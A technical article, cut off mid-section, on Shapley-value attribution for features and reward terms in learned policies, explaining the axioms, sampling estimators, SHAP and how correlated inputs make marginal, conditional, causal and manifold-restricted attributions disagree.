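# Shapley-value attribution of reward terms in learned policies, and what correlation does to it

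## Shapley values, reward terms and the choices that define an attribution

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the contributors who produced it. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds when it joins those already present, taken over every order in which they could all join. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to value taking part in a game. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys later uses in which the contributors are input features, training examples, owners of datasets, models in an ensemble and reinforcement-learning agents.

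When a system learns by trial and error, it learns a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. The policy depends on many inputs at once, and the reward that shaped it usually has several terms. An engineer may want to know which of those terms influenced the behaviour most. Shapley values can quantify the contribution of each input or each reward term, but they become hard to interpret when the contributors are correlated, because the same effect could then be credited to several of them.

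### Three players and six orders

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N. Each subset is called a coalition, and players outside it are treated as absent. Economists read v(S) as the money that the members of S could earn on their own. In machine learning, it may be an accuracy, a prediction or a reward. Many authors call v the "value function", but reinforcement learning already uses that name for the reward an agent can expect from a given situation, so "coalition value" is the safer term for v(S).

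Rozemberczki and colleagues work through a small game in which v is the value of a coalition. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. The empty coalition is worth 0. If the players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the rise in v when that player joins. In the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 contributes 7, player 2 contributes 11 by raising v from 7 to 18, and player 3 contributes 7 by raising it from 18 to 25. In the reverse order, player 3 contributes 14, player 2 contributes 9 and player 1 contributes 2. There is no reason to prefer one order over another, so the Shapley value is each player's mean marginal contribution over all six orders.

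| Order of arrival | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Mean (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 32/6 ≈ 5.33 |
| Player 2 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 50/6 ≈ 8.33 |
| Player 3 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 68/6 ≈ 11.33 |

The shares add up to 25, because the contributions in every order do.

With more players it is easier to count coalitions than orders. Write |S| for the number of players in S. The Shapley value of player i is then

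$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. For player 1, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either of the others alone and 1/3 for joining both, which gives 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3 = 32/6 again. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". The coalition consists of the players who arrive before i in a random order, so every coalition size is equally likely.

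Leave-one-out takes less computation. It removes one player at a time from the full set and records the drop. Here the drops are 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 13, about half of the 25 to be explained.

The missing credit comes from overlaps between the players' contributions. The separate values of players 2 and 3 add up to 25, but the pair is worth only 23, an overlap of 2. Combining all three players loses a further 5. The Shapley value divides each overlap equally among the players involved and subtracts the shares from their separate values, so player 2 receives 11 − 2/2 − 5/3 = 8.33. This produces credit splitting, the division of one effect among several players that carry the same information or reward the same behaviour. For example, two perfect duplicates that are worth 10 each alone and still 10 together receive 5 each, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero.

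### The four axioms and the limits of uniqueness

Shapley started from properties that a division ought to have and showed that only one division has them all. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list them in the usual modern form:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the value of the full set. This assumes that the empty coalition ∅ is worth nothing. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses the general form, in which the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).
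- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two other games, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Some sources list three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, for example, uses Shapley's original list, which combines efficiency and the null player into one condition.

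Sarpong and Commey sketch why no other rule satisfies the axioms. They start with the simplest games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some team T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null and get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they must split the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of these team games, so additivity fixes the shares in all games. In the example, the overlaps of 2 and 5 correspond to weights of −2 and −5.

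All four axioms are needed to single out the Shapley value, as the same three-player game shows. Without the null-player axiom, an equal split of the 25 would also qualify. Without symmetry, we could give each player its marginal contribution in a single fixed order, for example 7, 11 and 7. Without efficiency, we could use the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. Its shares here are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which sum to 26.25 instead of 25. Without additivity, we could divide the total equally among the players that are not null.

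Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) accepts it for linear models, where people already treat a large coefficient as a sign of importance, but questions its use elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with mean zero. Averaging over the values of any absent input makes the average prediction zero, so every coalition except the full one is worth nothing. All the inputs then get equal credit, even if one is 10 and another is 0.1. This division satisfies all four axioms but is of little use to someone who wants to know which input to change.

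So the uniqueness result concerns how to divide a v that somebody has already chosen. Shapley's 1953 paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), lists among its inherited assumptions that characteristic functions (the v's) represent games adequately. In machine learning the analyst has to choose v, and several candidates usually look reasonable. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same model has many Shapley values despite the uniqueness result, depending on how each one refers to the model, the training data and the context of the explanation.

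### A robot with three reward terms

Consider a four-legged robot that learns to walk by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and adjusting to a numerical reward. At each time step t it observes a state (joint angles, tilt, forward velocity), chooses an action (the torques at its joints) and receives a reward r_t. Its policy maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with a discount on later ones:

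$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

This robot's reward has three components, or reward terms. The speed term pays for forward velocity, the stability term pays for staying upright, and the smoothness term charges for jerky changes of torque. A weighted sum combines them:

$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{speed}} + w_2\, r_{\text{stability}} + w_3\, r_{\text{smoothness}}$$

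The preference weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent how much the designer cares about each term relative to the others. A scalarisation is any rule that turns several objectives into one number to optimise, such as the weighted sum or a product of the terms.

Suppose, for example, that a run of the trained robot earns 40 for speed, 60 for stability and −20 for smoothness, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The return is 40 + 30 − 4 = 66.

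The weights alone don't show how important each term is, because they also convert units. If the designer measures speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, w₁ has to fall a hundredfold for the robot to learn the same gait. The weighted returns of 40, 30 and −4 are a better guide to how much each term contributes to the score, but they may not show how much each term shaped the behaviour. A robot that falls over covers no ground, so the stability term may be responsible for much of the return credited to speed.

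### Players, total and absence

Computing Shapley values for this robot requires three choices: what the players are, what total to divide among them, and what it means for a player to be absent. The value function v defines the last two. Sarpong and Commey, writing about input features, say the choice of v is often the most consequential one in a Shapley attribution.

Defining what it means for a sensor or reward term to be absent takes the most thought. A trained network needs a reading from every sensor, so the analyst cannot leave one out. The analyst can instead substitute a fixed baseline value, such as zero, or average the network's output over recorded readings, either ignoring the sensors that are present or conditioning on their values. A reward term can be removed by setting its weight to zero, either when scoring a finished policy, which leaves the policy's behavior unchanged,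 or before training, which requires a separate policy for every coalition.

| Players | Total to divide | Meaning of "absent" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | One torque command | Average over recorded readings | What drove this action? |
| Sensor readings | Return over whole runs | Baseline value throughout the run | Which sensors does performance depend on? |
| Reward terms | Return of the finished policy | Zero weight in scoring, same behaviour | How does the score break down? |
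| Reward terms | Distance covered without a fall | Zero weight in training, new policy for each coalition | Which terms does learning to walk need? |
| Preference weights | Change in walking speed from a default design | Weight at its default | Which stated preference moved the outcome? |

In the third game, each term adds the same weighted return to every coalition it joins, so the Shapley values equal those returns, which are 40, 30 and −4. In the fourth game, the terms can interact, and the Shapley values may be quite different. The total in that game is a distance because policies trained on different rewards have to be compared on a common measure.

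Even when the players and the model are fixed, changing the definition of an absent player can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the prediction at 0, so each receives 1/2. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first input already has its baseline value, so the second receives all the credit. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask that studies report the ones they made, which seems a minimum requirement for any study that presents a ranking.

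### The cost of 2ⁿ coalitions

The formula needs v(S) for every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ of them: 8 for three players, 1,024 for ten, 1,048,576 for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of players grows. With reward terms, there may be few coalitions, but each one can take a lot of computation to evaluate. Eight terms form 256 coalitions, which would require 1,280 training runs at five runs per coalition.

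The standard remedy is permutation sampling, which starts from the empty coalition, adds the players one by one in a random order, and records how much v changes at each step. Each player's Shapley value is estimated by averaging its changes over many random orders. One pass through an order takes n + 1 evaluations of v and yields a marginal contribution for every player. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the estimate is unbiased and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

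How many orders are enough? An earlier analysis relied on the central limit theorem, which holds only as the sample grows without limit. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, replaced it with bounds for finite samples. If a player's marginal contributions span a range r, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of orders m satisfies

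$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\, r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Player 1 in the three-player game has contributions between 2 and 7, so r = 5. Keeping the error below 0.5 with 95% probability takes 185 sampled orders. Sampling makes no sense in a game with only six orders, but the formula does not depend on the number of players. In a game of twenty players with the same range, 185 orders would still be enough for any one player, and 335 would be enough for all twenty at once, which would take about 7,000 evaluations instead of a million. An analyst who knows only the variance σ² of the contributions can use a second bound, m ≥ σ²/(δε²), which gives 445 orders for player 1.

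Choosing the orders more carefully reduces the number needed for a given accuracy. One method pairs each random order with its reverse, so that a player who arrives early in one arrives late in the other. For player 1, this halves the variance of the estimate for the same number of orders. Mitchell and colleagues chose orders that spread evenly over the space of permutations, which gave smaller errors than existing methods for the same number of model evaluations.

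None of this corrects errors in the coalition values themselves. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) derives a two-part error bound for a case in which v is itself a trained approximation. The first part shrinks as the number of sampled orders grows. The second part is unaffected by sampling and equals twice the largest error in v, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values and each may be wrong. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) reports an experiment on games with uncertain coalition values, where the games must be sampled as well as the orders. Variation between sampled games was the dominant source of variance in the estimated average Shapley values. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since two training runs on an identical reward can produce different policies. If v(S) comes from a single run per coalition, sampling more orders mostly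 gives a more precise average of noisy values.

### What SHAP adds

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP keeps Shapley's division rule and makes the three choices for explaining a single prediction f(x). The players are the input features. The total is the difference between f(x) and the model's average prediction. The analyst treats an absent feature's value as unknown, so v(S) is the expected prediction given the features in S. For a linear model with independent features, feature i receives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

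The expectation is hard to compute for most models, so Lundberg and Lee offer a shortcut that treats the features as independent and fills in the absent ones from their overall distribution. According to Sarpong and Commey, Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, does this by default. SHAP is therefore defined with a conditional expectation but usually calculated with a marginal one. When features are correlated, the two can give different results, although both are called SHAP values.

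Kernel SHAP fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features are present, and weights the coalitions so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. With four features, each coalition of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and each coalition of two gets 1/8. The fit must match v(S) exactly for the empty and full coalitions. Fitting all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values, but in practice the analyst fits a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer model evaluations than direct sampling for similar accuracy. They also described faster versions for particular kinds of model, and an older, related method that refits the model on every subset of features.

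A SHAP chart for the walking robot would thus rank sensor readings by their effect on an action. Ranking the reward terms requires a different v, and it also changes what correlation means. Two inputs are correlated when their readings rise and fall together in the data, so a fixed model could use either one to make much the same prediction. Correlation between reward terms means that the behaviour that earns one tends to earn the other, so training on either alone can produce much of the same policy.

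## Two correlated inputs to a fixed model

Suppose the walking robot has two tilt sensors, and one motor applies a torque equal to the first reading, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The controller receives the second reading, but it has no effect on the output. Each reading has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the correlation between them is ρ. The controller stays fixed throughout, since refitting a model without one of its inputs raises separate problems. The average output is 0, so the Shapley values must add up to x₁.

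The obvious division gives everything to sensor 1. Whether the Shapley value does the same depends on how the analyst fills in a missing reading. Marginal (or interventional) attribution draws the missing reading from its overall distribution, regardless of the reading that is present. Conditional attribution draws it from its distribution given the reading that is present. Conditional attribution is also called "on-manifold" because it uses only combinations of readings that occur in the data, and the region where these combinations lie is called the data manifold.

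| Coalition | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | x₁ | x₁ |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | ρx₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The two columns differ only in the entry where just the second reading is known. The expected output there is still 0 under marginal attribution, while conditional attribution uses the best prediction of x₁ from x₂, which is ρx₂.

The two sensors can be added in either order, and each sensor's attribution is its average contribution over the two orders. Under conditional attribution, sensor 2 contributes ρx₂ if added first and nothing if added second, so its attribution is ρx₂/2. Sensor 1 contributes x₁ if added first and x₁ − ρx₂ if added second, so its attribution is x₁ − ρx₂/2. When both readings are 1 and ρ = 0.9, the marginal attributions are (1, 0) and the conditional ones are (0.55, 0.45), so conditional attribution gives nearly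 half the credit to sensor 2, which the controller ignores.

Conditional attributions can be sizeable even when the output equals its average. This happens when sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 reads 1, which gives attributions of −0.45 and 0.45. Sensor 2's reading alone makes the expected output positive, and sensor 1 gets an equal and opposite attribution because its reading brings the output back to the average.

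### The linear formula and a reversed sign

The same steps work for any linear model f(x₁, x₂) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. The constant β₀ appears in every coalition value and cancels, so it can be dropped. The conditional coalition values are then

$$v(\{1\})=\beta_1x_1+\rho\beta_2x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=\beta_2x_2+\rho\beta_1x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$$

Input 1 contributes v({1}) if it arrives first. If it arrives second, it contributes v({1,2}) − v({2}), which is β₁x₁ − ρβ₁x₂. Averaging the two, and doing the same for input 2, gives

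$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives an equivalent pair of formulas. The leading terms, β₁x₁ and β₂x₂, are the marginal attributions. The remaining terms are equal and opposite, so conditional attribution shifts credit from one input to the other without changing the total. No credit shifts when ρ = 0 or when β₂x₁ = β₁x₂, for example when the two coefficients are equal and the two readings are equal. The two methods can therefore agree for particular readings even when the inputs are strongly correlated.

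The formula requires the expected value of one input, given the other, to be a linear function of that other input. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) points out that this holds for all elliptically symmetric distributions, including the normal and the multivariate t. The paper also derives a version for any number of inputs, which multiplies the model's gradient by a matrix that does not depend on the input being explained. The matrix takes a lot of computation, but the analyst can reuse it for every later input.

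Now take β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = −3, with both readings at 1 and ρ = 0.9. The output is −2.8. The marginal attributions are 0.2 and −3. The conditional attribution of input 1 is

$$\phi_1=0.2+0.45\times(-3-0.2)=-1.24$$

and input 2 gets −1.56. Turning up x₁ by hand always raises this model's output, yet x₁ receives a large negative share.

Input 1's score is the mean of its contributions in the two orders. If input 1 comes first, its reading of 1 implies that x₂ is probably near 0.9, so the expected output drops from 0 to 0.2 − 2.7 = −2.5. If it comes second, the output rises from −2.82 to −2.80. The mean of −2.5 and 0.02 is −1.24. With these coefficients and readings, φ₁ = 0.2 − 1.6ρ, so the sign reverses once ρ exceeds just 0.125. An engineer who damped sensor 1 because of its negative score, hoping to raise the torque, would lower it instead.

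Correlation can still affect marginal attribution. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the average output is ρ because the absent inputs keep their correlation. At (1, 1), each input's attribution is (1 − ρ)/2. This is 0.5 for independent inputs and 0.05 at ρ = 0.9, where the average is already close to the output of 1. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula for quadratic models under marginal sampling contains the same covariance term.

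### Why the null-player axiom still holds

The tilt sensor's positive score doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to v, not f. In the conditional game, sensor 2 raises v from 0 to 0.9 when it is added first, so it isn't a null player, even though f doesn't use it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a smaller example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two binary inputs are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with probability ½, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the output exceeds its average by ½, and conditional attribution gives each input ¼. A nonzero conditional Shapley value therefore doesn't show that the model depends on the input. Janzing and colleagues accept that no axiom has failed, but say that what matters to a user is whether an input the model doesn't use gets zero.

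Sundararajan and Najmi reach the same conclusion in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. They write that the axioms still hold for the conditional v but have no natural interpretation for it. Their example is a model that returns y² and ignores its other input, x. On one rare row, x and y are both 5, and the model predicts 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. With the conditional v, x and y each receive an attribution of 11.25.

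They also found the effect in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients. A sparse linear model used only three of the ten features, but conditional attribution gave the other seven nonzero scores. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about fairness audits, where an auditor who relied on conditional attribution could conclude that a lender's model used a protected attribute even if the lender had left it out.

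### Inputs that never occur

Marginal attribution avoids this problem, but it queries the model at combinations of readings that the robot would almost never produce. To value sensor 2 alone at x₂ = 1, it averages f over pairs (X₁, 1), with X₁ drawn from its overall distribution. At ρ = 0.9, the real first readings that accompany x₂ = 1 have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. About 36% of the marginal draws fall more than three of these standard deviations from that mean, compared with 0.3% of real readings.

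Evaluating f = x₁ on input combinations absent from the data does no harm, because the formula is the same everywhere. But training does not fix a network's output for combinations it never saw. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 who holds a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and an engineered third input equal to x₁x₂. When the third input is absent, marginal attribution fills it in without regard to the first two, so in almost every query it no longer equals x₁x₂.

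As a result, two models that agree on all real data can receive different marginal attributions. Suppose the two tilt sensors always give identical readings. The models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ then always produce the same torque. At (1, 1) their marginal attributions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), whereas conditional attribution gives (0.5, 0.5) to all three, as the linear formula confirms with ρ = 1. Marginal attribution is right if the analyst cares about how the controller uses each sensor, and conditional attribution is right if the analyst cares about its behaviour on real inputs. How the controller uses each sensor matters a great deal if a cable to sensor 1 might come loose.

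In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) measured both faults in an experiment similar to the tilt-sensor example. The true function was x₁, and the inputs were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.85. A second model equalled x₁ inside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data and added 5x₂ outside it. Both models had a test error of 0. Taufiq and colleagues then computed attributions at 500 points and counted how often each input ranked first.

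For the true function, marginal attribution always ranked input 1 first, while conditional attribution ranked the unused input 2 first at more than 30% of the points. The formula for f = x₁ predicts this share, since input 2 has the larger score whenever x₁ lies between 0 and ρx₂. This happens with probability arcsin(ρ)/π, or 32% at ρ = 0.85. For the altered model, marginal attribution ranked input 2 first at more than half of the points, even though the alteration affected almost none of the data.

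An attacker can also exploit this weakness. Taufiq and colleagues repeated an attack by Slack and colleagues on two public datasets, one of which covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs and only two invented columns on unrealistic ones. Under marginal attribution, an invented column was the top feature for more people than race was, so an auditor would have missed the bias. Conditional attribution also failed the test, because Taufiq and colleagues had made the invented columns correlate with race, and the method gave those columns credit for the correlation.

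### The case for each method

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal attribution with a causal argument. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as the robot's actual tilt, from the number that enters the algorithm. The number can be changed without changing the world, and the inputs to an algorithm cause its output whatever causes what outside the computer. In the notation of causal inference, do(X₁ = x₁) means setting an input to x₁ by intervention, as opposed to observing that it has that value. Setting one input leaves the others with the joint distribution they had before, so

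$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

where S̄ is the set of absent inputs. The right-hand side is the marginal coalition value. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP's marginal shortcut was the right quantity all along, and wrote partly to dissuade others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with the values of a fixed baseline input. Averaging that method over baselines drawn from the data gives marginal attribution, and both versions give an unused feature a score of zero. They also found a practical fault in conditional attribution. If the readings are continuous and no value occurs twice in the data, conditioning on any one reading leaves only the row being explained. The feature added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same score.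 In the tilt-sensor example, the scores would be (0.5, 0.5) even if the sensors were independent. Averaging over rows with similar readings helps, but the scores depend on how similar the rows have to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to set that threshold.

On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for conditional values in risk management. Their objection, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, is that marginal attribution evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. The scores of 11 and −10 above are an example. Frye and colleagues raised a similar concern. According to Taufiq and colleagues, Frye's group addressed it by estimating the conditional expectation with a second model, trained on inputs with some features masked. Taufiq and colleagues consider that second model even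 harder to train than the model being explained.

There is also a case for giving credit to an unused input. Kumar and colleagues relate it to work by Adler and colleagues on indirect influence, which defines a feature's information as what the other features can reveal about it. In redlining, a lender that never asks about race can still discriminate through postcodes. An auditor looking for such a proxy may welcome a nonzero score for race. But the score doesn't prove discrimination, because race could also get a nonzero score in a harmless model that happens to use a correlated feature.

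Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and reject both kinds of score as general measures of importance. Their best argument against the conditional kind concerns duplicates. Suppose that the robot's log contains a second copy of the unused sensor's reading and the analyst includes it as a third player. At ρ = 0.9, with every reading at 1, sensor 1's share falls from 0.55 to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.1=0.40$$

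and the two copies receive 0.30 each. Together the unused columns now outrank the only input the controller uses. More copies would push sensor 1 towards 0.10. The model and its behaviour are the same in every case, so the ranking depends on how many columns the analyst chose to list. Marginal attribution isn't affected by this duplication, since the copies get zero, but Kumar and colleagues reject it for its reliance on unrealistic queries.

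Rozenfeld dismisses the conditional approach as fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. His reasoning applies when someone reads the score as an effect, since a score of −1.24 is a bad guide to what happens if an engineer alters x₁. The score makes sense as a statement about information, because a high first reading predicts a low output, but people usually look at a feature ranking to decide what to change.

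### Adding causal knowledge

If sensor 2 gets credit only because it is correlated with sensor 1, it should help to know what causes the correlation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the average over all orders but defines v(S) as the expected output after actively setting the features in S. Unlike the method of Janzing and colleagues, it includes causal relations between the features. A feature can therefore get credit indirectly, by changing another feature that the model uses.

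The tilt sensors could be correlated for three simple reasons. If both respond to the tilt of the robot's body, or if sensor 1 drives sensor 2, setting sensor 2 does not affect sensor 1, and the attribution is (1, 0). If sensor 2 drives sensor 1, perhaps because sensor 1 is a noisy relay of sensor 2, setting x₂ = 1 raises the expected x₁ to 0.9, and the attribution is (0.55, 0.45). In this third case, the credit for the unused input reflects a real effect on the torque.

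*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom. It keeps conditional coalition values but averages only over orders consistent with what the analyst knows, typically with causes before their effects. If sensor 1 drives sensor 2, the only permitted order is 1, 2, and the attribution is (1, 0). If sensor 2 drives sensor 1, the attribution is (0.1, 0.9). An analyst who doesn't know the direction must allow both orders, which gives the ordinary conditional split.

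Rozenfeld uses this to explain where conditional values come from. The average of (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9) is (0.55, 0.45), so conditional attribution gives equal weight to two causal accounts that cannot both be true, and both are false if the sensors have a common cause. Reversing one causal arrow moves sensor 2's share from 0 to 0.9, which supports Kumar and colleagues' view that the method's sensitivity to prior knowledge is a significant limitation.

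The causal methods can also reverse the sign of an input's score. In the model 0.2x₁ − 3x₂, if x₁ drives x₂, then raising x₁ in the world also raises x₂ and lowers the output. Causal Shapley values therefore give x₁ a score of −1.15, despite its positive coefficient. This score is sensible for someone who can act on the world, but would mislead someone who can only rescale the controller's inputs.

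### Keeping the queries near the data

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise they call ManifoldShap. It fills in absent inputs by intervention, as marginal attribution does when the inputs don't affect each other, but discards every combination outside a chosen region Z:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z]$$

The model's behaviour outside Z then cannot affect the scores. In practice, the analyst either trains a classifier to recognise realistic inputs or estimates the density of the data and keeps the high-density regions.

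For the tilt sensors, let Z be the highest-density ellipse that contains 99.9% of the data. When x₂ = 1, the ellipse includes first readings from −0.66 to 2.46, and the marginal draws in that range average 0.41. Half of that goes to sensor 2, so the attribution is about (0.80, 0.20). An ellipse that contains 95% of the data gives (0.67, 0.33), and one that barely includes the point (1, 1) gives a result close to the conditional split. Sensor 2 therefore still gets credit even though the model doesn't use it, and the amount depends on the size chosen for the ellipse, which is not part of the model.

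Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. They prove that, when the features do not influence one another, an unused input gets zero attribution if Z is a box, meaning that each input's permitted range doesn't depend on the others. But a box wide enough to contain the tilt data also contains the corners where the two sensors' readings flatly disagree, and the method was designed to avoid querying the model there.

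The compromise, ManifoldShap, did fairly well in their experiments. With the true function x₁, it ranked the unused input first at 4% of the points. With the altered model, it did so at about 10%, a lower share than any other method they tried. On the two public datasets, it ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented column first.

An earlier proposal, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. Its modified null-player axiom guarantees an input zero attribution only if neither the model nor the density depends on that input. In the tilt-sensor example, with a baseline of (0, 0), sensor 2 still receives about 44% of the total. The total is 0.22 instead of 1 because the method distributes the product of output and density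 among the inputs. Taufiq and colleagues give a model that depends only on x₁ but for which this product depends only on x₂, so the version of the method that averages over baselines gives zero to the only input the model uses.

The table collects the attributions for both models at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.9.

| Method | f = x₁ | f = 0.2x₁ − 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (0.20, −3.00) |
| Conditional | (0.55, 0.45) | (−1.24, −1.56) |
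| Causal, common cause | (1, 0) | (0.20, −3.00) |
| Causal, x₁ drives x₂ | (1, 0) | (−1.15, −1.65) |
| Causal, x₂ drives x₁ | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.11, −2.91) |
| Asymmetric, x₁ first | (1, 0) | (−2.50, −0.30) |
| Asymmetric, x₂ first | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.02, −2.82) |
| ManifoldShap, 99.9% ellipse | (0.80, 0.20) | (−0.45, −2.35) |
| ManifoldShap, 95% ellipse | (0.67, 0.33) | (−0.85, −1.95) |

Every row for f = x₁ sums to 1, and every row for the second model sums to −2.8, so efficiency gives no basis for choosing between rows for the same model.

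### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Sarpong and Commey treat marginal and conditional attribution as answers to different questions. Marginal attribution measures how the prediction changes when someone forces a feature to a reference value, which suits debugging and studying a model's mechanism. Conditional attribution measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value, which suits assessing predictive importance in the population the data came from. Rozenfeld cites an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues that similarly distinguishes being true to the model from being true to the data.

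For tabular data and tree-based models, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values as the default, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation is structural and meaningful, such as when one column is a function of another. Yet they also list correlated features as a failure mode, with conditional or manifold-aware values as the mitigation, so the default has a known fault. They argue that "the Shapley value of feature i" is underdetermined if a study doesn't specify its coalition value.

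Papers also label the same method differently. Sarpong and Commey describe the values of Frye and colleagues as interventional, computed over realistic inputs, while Taufiq and colleagues describe them as estimates of the conditional expectation. These descriptions would give different numbers for the tilt sensors, so a study should state the formula for v(S) as well as the method's name.

For a fixed controller, marginal attribution seems the better starting point for deciding which input to repair, remove or rescale. The analyst needs to check how many of the queries were realistic, which can be done by comparing each filled-in input with the nearest recorded ones. If many are far from any recorded input, the scores partly reflect how the network extrapolates.

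## Correlated predictors when the model is refitted

The tilt-sensor controller never changed, so the analyst had to fill in any absent reading. When the aim is to measure how well each reading predicts an outcome, the analyst can instead drop a reading and fit a new model to the rest. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but the new model can learn to use a correlated reading in place of the dropped one.

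Suppose an engineer wants to predict Y, the distance the robot drifts sideways in the next second, from its two tilt readings. The readings again have a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The true relationship is Y = X₁ + ε, where ε is noise independent of both readings. The coefficients are therefore β = (1, 0), and adding reading 2 does not improve a prediction that already uses reading 1.

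Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with a simpler measure for problems of this kind. They study the regression function μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], the best possible prediction of the outcome from all the predictors, rather than how a particular fitted model works.

### Leaving out one predictor

The simpler measure is LOCO, short for Leave Out COvariates. It is a leave-one-out score in which the analyst refits the model after dropping a predictor and records how much the squared prediction error rises:

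$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr]$$

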